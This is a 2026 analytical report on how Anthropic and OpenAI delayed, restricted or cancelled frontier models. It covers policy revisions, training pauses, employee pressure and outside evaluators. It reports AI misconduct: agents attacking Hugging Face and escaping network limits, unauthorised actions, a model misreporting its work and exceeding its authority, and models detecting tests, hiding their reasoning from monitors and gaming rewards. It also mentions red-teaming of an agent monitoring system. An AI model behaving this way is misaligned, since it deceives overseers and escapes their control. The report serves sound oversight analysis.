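Anthropic has met several of its roadmap goals. By April it had launched research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It also aimed to build an internal system that was at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run over the previous months. This is real progress on a hard problem, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the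 result.

Anthropic's October Roadmap added a framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. It changed the Long-Term Benefit Trust's powers and the threshold for new weapons, and clarified in April 2026 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4, from July, lets the company limit unredacted Risk Reports to about 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. In return, Anthropic must publicly disclose when it redacts something.

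Version 3.4 also narrows the threshold for automated research. The threshold is not met if AI progress stays steady or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration, which it concedes has been hard to define.

### When Anthropic will wait

The current policy still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

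| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes |
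| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, at a similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has a large gap. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no specific obligation to wait, although it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is probably the most likely situation, since Amodei puts American developers a few months apart at most. The promises may already matter, because Anthropic has told investors that it has met the threshold for automated research. But they require clear evidence about rivals, which the company will rarely have.

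### The case for dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. According to GovAI, he said the biggest change in version 3 was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, and he expected it to upset people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that Anthropic had always included a warning that it might revise away key commitments if other developers did not have similar ones. On this view, the company had never quite made a binding promise and was correcting the impression that it had.

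Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old approach had been a mistake. Meeting ASL-3 had taken a lot of effort, and no company could currently reach some of the higher levels of security. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by the time it needed them, but he wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Without regulation, a company that paused alone would fall behind, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

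The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because declaring that it had crossed a high threshold would force the company to pay for very expensive protections or stop. Anthropic could avoid both by deciding that the evidence was unclear, which it usually was. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

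In February 2026 Anthropic abolished the threshold that required an affirmative case, two weeks after judging, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. By November, when crossing the new threshold would have much milder consequences for the company, it was willing to tell investors that it had crossed it. These facts give some support to Karnofsky's claim that the old rules discouraged candour. They also fit a less flattering explanation, that the company removed a burdensome rule shortly before it would have applied.

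GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but came to prefer the change. They saw three options for the company: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They thought that pausing would have meant falling behind, and that using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about what it would really do.

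### What the critics object to

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he wrote on thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people had relied on the company's promises, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Karnofsky's argument depends on a failure of coordination, so this trust matters. If developers will only slow down together, each has to believe the others' promises, and Anthropic, the company best known for making such promises, had just withdrawn its own.

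The escape clause is a weaker defence than it may seem. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the policy would have read a clause about an extreme emergency and consultation with governments, and the much broader footnote came a year later. GovAI also faults Anthropic for letting people believe that the pause commitment was binding.

In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and he saw little in it that would force the company to do anything it did not already want to do. He was also surprised that Anthropic did not promise to at least try very hard to meet the standard it recommends to others, which it says the industry needs to keep the risk low. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who argued that if Anthropic fell short of those recommendations while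 in the lead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance would have largely failed. A critic on the forum LessWrong, who writes as aysja, was concerned that Anthropic did not trust itself to measure the abilities that might call for a pause.

Anthropic argues that it needs to stay at the front because the world would be less safe if careful developers fell behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's own race to build more powerful AI makes others race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would have some effect, but less than setting an example from the front. If Mowshowitz is right, a unilateral pause would do less harm than Anthropic assumes, and it might even slow the whole field a little. Nobody has tested this with a long pause, so both sides are guessing how rivals would react.

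GovAI's remaining concerns are more practical. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have been costly, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will get far less attention. Other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. GovAI also argues that if Anthropic really believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation. It suggested promises Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

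### What a revisable promise can still do

A company that can rewrite its promises still loses something by doing so. Suppose abandoning a promise would cost a developer $300 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill. The developer will probably keep the promise if doing so means a delay that costs $100 million, but not if the delay costs $1 billion. An escape clause reduces the loss from backing out, because the company can claim that it followed its own rules. Revisable promises are therefore most useful for moderately expensive protections and least useful in a close race over a very dangerous model.

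Anthropic's record roughly fits this pattern. Its 2023 policy led it to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, at a cost it considered reasonable, and some other developers adopted similar ones. It dropped its promises about pausing and about stronger security before they had become much of a burden. But a company can also act without a promise. In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic put off its next pretraining run and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required either step, so outsiders could not have counted on them.

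A written policy also lets outsiders compare each version with the next. Critics could argue about the ASL-4 promise only because Anthropic had published the promise and, later, a record of its withdrawal. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, which gives it a reason to revise a rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker rule and apply it the same day. If the policy had required a month's notice, the stricter insider rule that Anthropic relaxed in May 2025 would still have applied when it released Opus 4 eight days later.

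## Models delayed, restricted or cancelled

Anthropic and OpenAI have each stopped training a model, limited who could use one or kept one off the market, sometimes when no published rule clearly required it. These decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities than promises, because the company gives something up. How much the company gave up and how much danger the decision prevented are harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

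### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it that year. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the model in the spring and preferred to use it for safety research. According to other accounts, training finished in the summer, and Anthropic wanted more time for testing and did not want to set off a race. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, so the delay lasted between about seven months and a year.

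OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was holding back its own model, and ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the world. Nobody can calculate how much the delay cost Anthropic, because it might not have had the same success by going first, but the cost could have been enormous. The delay also did not prevent a race among AI companies, which began with ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic said it eventually released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This was an early form of the marginal-risk argument. A company that reasons this way will hold a model back while it is ahead and release it once a rival catches up, so its rivals largely determine how long the delay lasts.

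### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of selling it to everyone. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards would make a general release safe. Companies with access could look for flaws in their own systems before most attackers had anything similar. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and that biological risks might soon follow.

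According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later said on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers outside the restricted group got a model of the same class in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with strict filters.

The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's sales. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, according to figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German guide for investors. During that second quarter, Anthropic was keeping its best model, Mythos, from most customers. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but the company could clearly afford to wait.

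Anthropic was growing so fast that it might also have lacked the chips to serve a model as large as Mythos Preview to everyone. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much per token as Fable 5 later did, which is consistent with a shortage. If so, Anthropic could not have made some of the sales it gave up. But a shortage would not explain the strict filters on Fable 5, which annoyed paying customers for months.

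### Training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause came after its models had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required a halt by default in that situation.

After the attack, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then built a narrower and more secure way to run code, and checked each kind of work before allowing it again. Some Astra training soon met the new standards, but a significant amount stayed on hold until engineers could move it to upgraded systems. Safety and alignment research had high priority for the move.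 The largest planned run also stayed on hold while OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

OpenAI said that meeting the higher standards had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Part of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. If it covered half of a company's computing, the total would rise by about 10%.

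Anthropic soon disclosed a pause of its own. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The pause lasted at most eleven days, ending on 1 October. The escape suggests that the August work had left at least one serious gap.

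These halts are hard to dismiss as publicity, because a company gains little by disclosing that its agents escaped twice in three months. But they are weak evidence that a company would stop without such a shock. OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed, and another attack on an outside company could have led to lawsuits or new laws, so even a purely selfish company might well have paused.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

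On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's Greek news report *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

GPT-6.1 was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas of OpenAI's alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also took actions that users had not authorised, without asking first, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

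Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though the company's framework assigned that decision to the chief executive or someone he chose. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its limits without showing what the company calls laziness, which means giving up or doing less than it could when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done.

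Suppose a cautious agent gives up on 20 of every 100 tasks and oversteps its authority on one, while a more persistent agent gives up on five and oversteps on four. The persistent agent finishes 15 more tasks and oversteps three more times. If each finished task is worth $20, the customer gains $300, so the persistent agent is the better choice only if the extra oversteps cost less than $100 each on average. One deleted database could cancel the gains from thousands of tasks. Dishonest reports from the agent make this worse, because customers can't repair damage they don't know about.

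OpenAI lost an October launch and a chance to present the model at a conference where it has often shown new products to programmers, a group it competes for with Anthropic. But it had other new models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that a spokesperson said others would follow soon. Cancelling an update costs a company in that position much less than it costs one whose current model is out of date.

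The decision also did more to protect customers than to protect anyone from accidents inside OpenAI. Jain said the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A company can keep using, in its own research, a model that doesn't meet this bar, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal tests.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. To show that it had raised its standard, OpenAI would need the new model to do clearly better than GPT-6 on the same tests of honesty and scope. Matching GPT-6 would only restore the earlier standard, and beating GPT-6.1 would not mean much because OpenAI had already judged that model unfit for sale.

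GPT-6 Astra is also a doubtful standard for judging a successor. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that safety testers found the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A successor could therefore score better partly by recognising more of the tests, so its behaviour in real use would be stronger evidence of its safety than its test scores.

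### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic announced its measures on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also started moving more than 100 employees into safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

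Anthropic delayed training without an incident to prompt it, because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time", according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company also postponed some releases because its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. Those releases are on hold, with no set date, until Anthropic considers its filters good enough.

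The company kept selling all its existing products. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers already had its latest models when the pause became public. But Amodei said that holding back internal and customer launches had caused "costly delays". The cost should grow as the pause continues, because these models go out of date within months.

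The staff transfers may turn out to set Anthropic back more than any other measure. Mathur reports that they include some of the company's senior technical team leaders, whose absence from their old teams is a much bigger loss than their pay. Anthropic is also checking major new training methods before using them, to see whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. If this check often leads the company to reject promising methods, it could slow research more than a single six-week delay.

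Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, so the wait's effect depends heavily on which work Anthropic classes as exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides this for itself. Some projects are both safety research and ordinary development. For example, a tool that finds mistakes in a model's code would make the model's successor safer and also help engineers build it faster.

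### What six weeks buys

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, produced the estimate with its own model of AI progress. The estimate assumes that the company delays one pretraining run by six weeks and continues its research. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

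Six weeks can shrink to a few days because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and a run that starts in January can use those improvements. What Anthropic loses for good is mainly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this help would have made research 6% faster. The permanent loss would then be

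42 days × 0.06 = about 2.5 days

The AI Futures model is far more detailed than this.

The estimate weakens the claim that the delay gave society much extra time, but it also suggests that the delay hurt Anthropic less. If dangerous capabilities arrive only three days late, the company has fallen only slightly behind in the race to automate research. It may still lose sales, because a finished product could reach customers six weeks late.

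Amodei's main stated purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment before training began, rather than to buy time. The delay will have been worthwhile if the next model is much harder to steal, even if it arrives only three days later, but it will have achieved very little if the weights are no safer in January.

The waiting period would have a larger effect, provided that it lasts. Lifland reports the group's median estimates of how much it would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. That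 estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when AI far surpasses people at almost everything. They estimated that a 14-day wait for each new model would delay this by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each model starts contributing to its successors later, but not much longer, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

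Amodei had argued in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but all of these delays are much shorter. The forecasts are uncertain, and the AI Futures Project has a strong view on the issue. It wants companies to pause AI research and governments to negotiate an international slowdown. But its estimates are also unfavorable to the measures it prefers to Anthropic's training delay. Lifland calls waiting periods promising but finds that 60 to 90 days would be too short.

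### The share price

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up 15.9% from $91.88 the previous Friday, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Its market value rose by about $190 billion, roughly eleven times its third-quarter revenue. If investors had rewarded the delay, this would be striking evidence for the race to the top, because it would show that a company can be cautious and grow richer at the same time.

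MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions reports of Anthropic's research on encryption and speculation that its November revenue had beaten expectations. Other technology shares rose too. 정 (2026) reports in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4%. The same article suggests that investors may have trusted Anthropic more because of its safety measures, and that some were looking for a bargain after the price fell below that of the share sale.

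MarketBeat's automated summary listed the training delay as bad news for the shares. This could be right even though the price rose. Without the announcement, the shares might have risen by 18%, or by only 10%, and we can't tell which from one day's closing price.

The shares were also volatile before the announcement, gaining 24% between their low on Wednesday 25 November and the close that Friday. According to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), investors were still working out how to value the company. A proper test would need many safety announcements, made on days with little other news, and would subtract the movement of similar shares, but Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks.

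### Publicity, rivals and weak products

Anthropic's critics have long noticed that its warnings tend to come when they suit the company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company called for an industry-wide slowdown on 4 June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. When Amodei called for a slower pace again in September, some readers dismissed his essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the sale, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

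Tech Trenches makes a more specific complaint about November. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After the listing, Amodei presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a delay made for safety can also lose shareholders money. The newsletter accepts that a date probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than an essay would be, though it does not show that the original date was realistic.

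The timing is also evidence against the simplest version of the marketing theory. Anthropic announced the November measures after selling its shares, so praise could no longer raise the sale price. But the company could still benefit from a better reputation with customers, staff and lawmakers, and its founders and employees still owned shares.

On LessWrong, a commenter named Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third, RogerDearnaley, thought the staff transfers made the package more than a change of schedule. Amodei says Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees,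 writing on thezvi that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto reports. Amodei is open about wanting to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

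Holding back releases may help American developers keep their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies kept each model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer to copy its abilities, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. But if only one company paused releases, its American rivals could keep selling and Chinese developers could copy their models instead. Anthropic, for example, would lose American customers without gaining much ground on Chinese developers.

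GPT-6.1 Astra best fits the suspicion that companies cancel only models they did not much want to sell. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, and OpenAI had newer models coming. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 was its most capable model for long tasks and that it cancelled the model because of the safety tests. Both explanations could be true. A company whose customers dislike dishonest agents has a commercial reason to guard against dishonesty, but this gives much less reassurance about dangers that customers never notice, such as a model slightly raising the chance that someone succeeds in building a weapon.

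Mythos Preview is the best example of a company restricting a clearly valuable model. Anthropic withheld its most capable model from most of its customers for months, while rivals were trying to catch up. Safety may not have been the only reason, but lack of demand is not a plausible explanation.

### Launches that nobody hears about

These cases are weak evidence of how often companies put safety first, because companies have good reason to announce that they held a model back and to keep quiet when they overrule their testers and launch. In a hypothetical example, staff raise serious objections to 20 launches. The company stops five, announces all five, and goes ahead with the other 15. If the dispute over one of those 15 leaks, the public hears of six disputes, and the company appears to have been cautious in 83% of them, when it was cautious in 25% of the 20 disputes.

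The release of GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts is one of the few exceptions to become public. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 in the same month, and someone who heard only about the cancellation would think the company much more cautious than someone who knew about both.

Companies do not always announce cautious decisions when they make them. A team may delay a launch by three weeks to fix a filter without telling anybody, and Anthropic's summer training pause became public only after it had begun. The public record can therefore understate companies' caution, but it can also overstate it, because companies choose which delays to publicise and outsiders have no list of the launches that went ahead despite objections.

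The main public cases compare as follows:

| Case | Reason the company gave | What it held back | For how long | Known cost | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Safety research and testing | Public release | About 7 to 12 months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT first | Release in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Strong hacking ability, inadequate safeguards | General release | February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Fable 5, with strict filters |
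| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Hugging Face attack; Astra possibly Critical | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | "Significant costs and delays" | GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Anthropic's summer 2026 pause | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | No figure | Tighter access to weights |
| OpenAI's September 2026 halt | An agent got past network restrictions | Training and tests of its strongest models | Until 1 October | At most 11 days | Two extra network blocks |
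| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest reports; exceeding its authority | The whole release | Permanently | An October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Higher standard for security and alignment | Next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Up to six weeks on a new product | Start planned for January |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Safeguards too weak against misuse | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | "Costly delays" | Existing models stay on sale |

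## How employees, outside evaluators and law change the decision

A company can hide that it overruled its testers only if everyone who knows stays quiet. Employees and outside evaluators can therefore make a risky launch more expensive without being able to stop it. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by launching a model over its testers' objections, but would lose $1 billion in customers, staff and legal costs if the public found out. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would raise the expected loss from $100 million to $300 million, which is more than the developer would gain from the launch.

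Fines and lawsuits also raise the cost of going ahead. A developer that waits loses few customers if the law makes its rivals wait too.

### Staff who sign, resign or talk

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 in early August (Willison, 2026).

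The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the whole field slow down if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signers he had talked to wanted the option to pause but did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

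Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed. According to a tally quoted in thezvi, based on rough employee counts from LinkedIn, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent.

An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so the letter put little pressure on that company. It probably did more to make caution easier to argue for, because a manager who wanted to propose a joint delay could now name senior people at rival companies who might agree to one. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording played down the danger. But milder wording is probably one reason so many people signed.

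Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also rejected the argument that a company should keep racing because its competitors will. He thought that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

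*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there in November, so Anthropic seems to tolerate blunt public criticism, at least from senior staff.

Three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Infobae noted that it repeated Coxon's diagnosis almost point by point without naming him, and differed mainly on the remedy. The resignation may have influenced the essay's timing, but Amodei had already signed the July letter. Resigning also weakens the cause, because the company loses someone who would have objected to the next decision. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders to resignation in 2024.

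On 24 November Axios described disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. On the technical side, the sources worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its rewards and get around its safeguards, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought these problems were fixable, but several thought their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

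OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The attack on Hugging Face had shown that Anthropic was right about internal models, but that point doesn't answer the employees who wanted to stop training.

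Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot check how bad the problems are, because the sources were anonymous and the companies have not released the models. The article still had political effects. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Anthropic announced its November measures six days later. The article could not have caused the training delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed in October, but it could have influenced the other measures or their timing.

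### Legal protection for staff

In a 2024 open letter, a group of mostly former OpenAI employees said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried the group was legal.

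California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.

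The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee who goes to a reporter instead, as Axios's sources did, cannot rely on it.

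An engineer worried about a launch can therefore alert the authorities fairly safely, while alerting the public is risky. But in the example at the start, the company lost $1 billion because the public found out. A confidential report would have a similar effect only if the attorney general acted on it.

### Evaluators with a desk in the office

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Infobae adds that they would get desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could also publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

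Before this, METR had worked mostly from documents. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR was once reluctant to call its work auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots.

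On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

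Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Middle | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact | No evaluator named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

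CNA cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access.

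OpenAI made a similar commitment after Anthropic did, according to thezvi. An employee of METR and another of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI benefited from giving critics access because it could fix these vulnerabilities before a misbehaving model exploited them.

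### Where the access falls short

Mowshowitz praised the original commitments but concluded that they had not fully held up in practice. He thinks the companies are not giving full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect and because opening everything up is expensive and annoying. For example, excluding model architecture protects a valuable secret, but an evaluator would need to know the architecture to judge whether a future model could do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

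The team also has only six people, in a company of about 5,300 employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR was chosen by Anthropic and can only publish its findings.

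METR does not take payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations and recently raised commitments of about $71 million. But developers give it free access to their models, which it also uses in its other research, so a company that disliked its findings could make that research harder.

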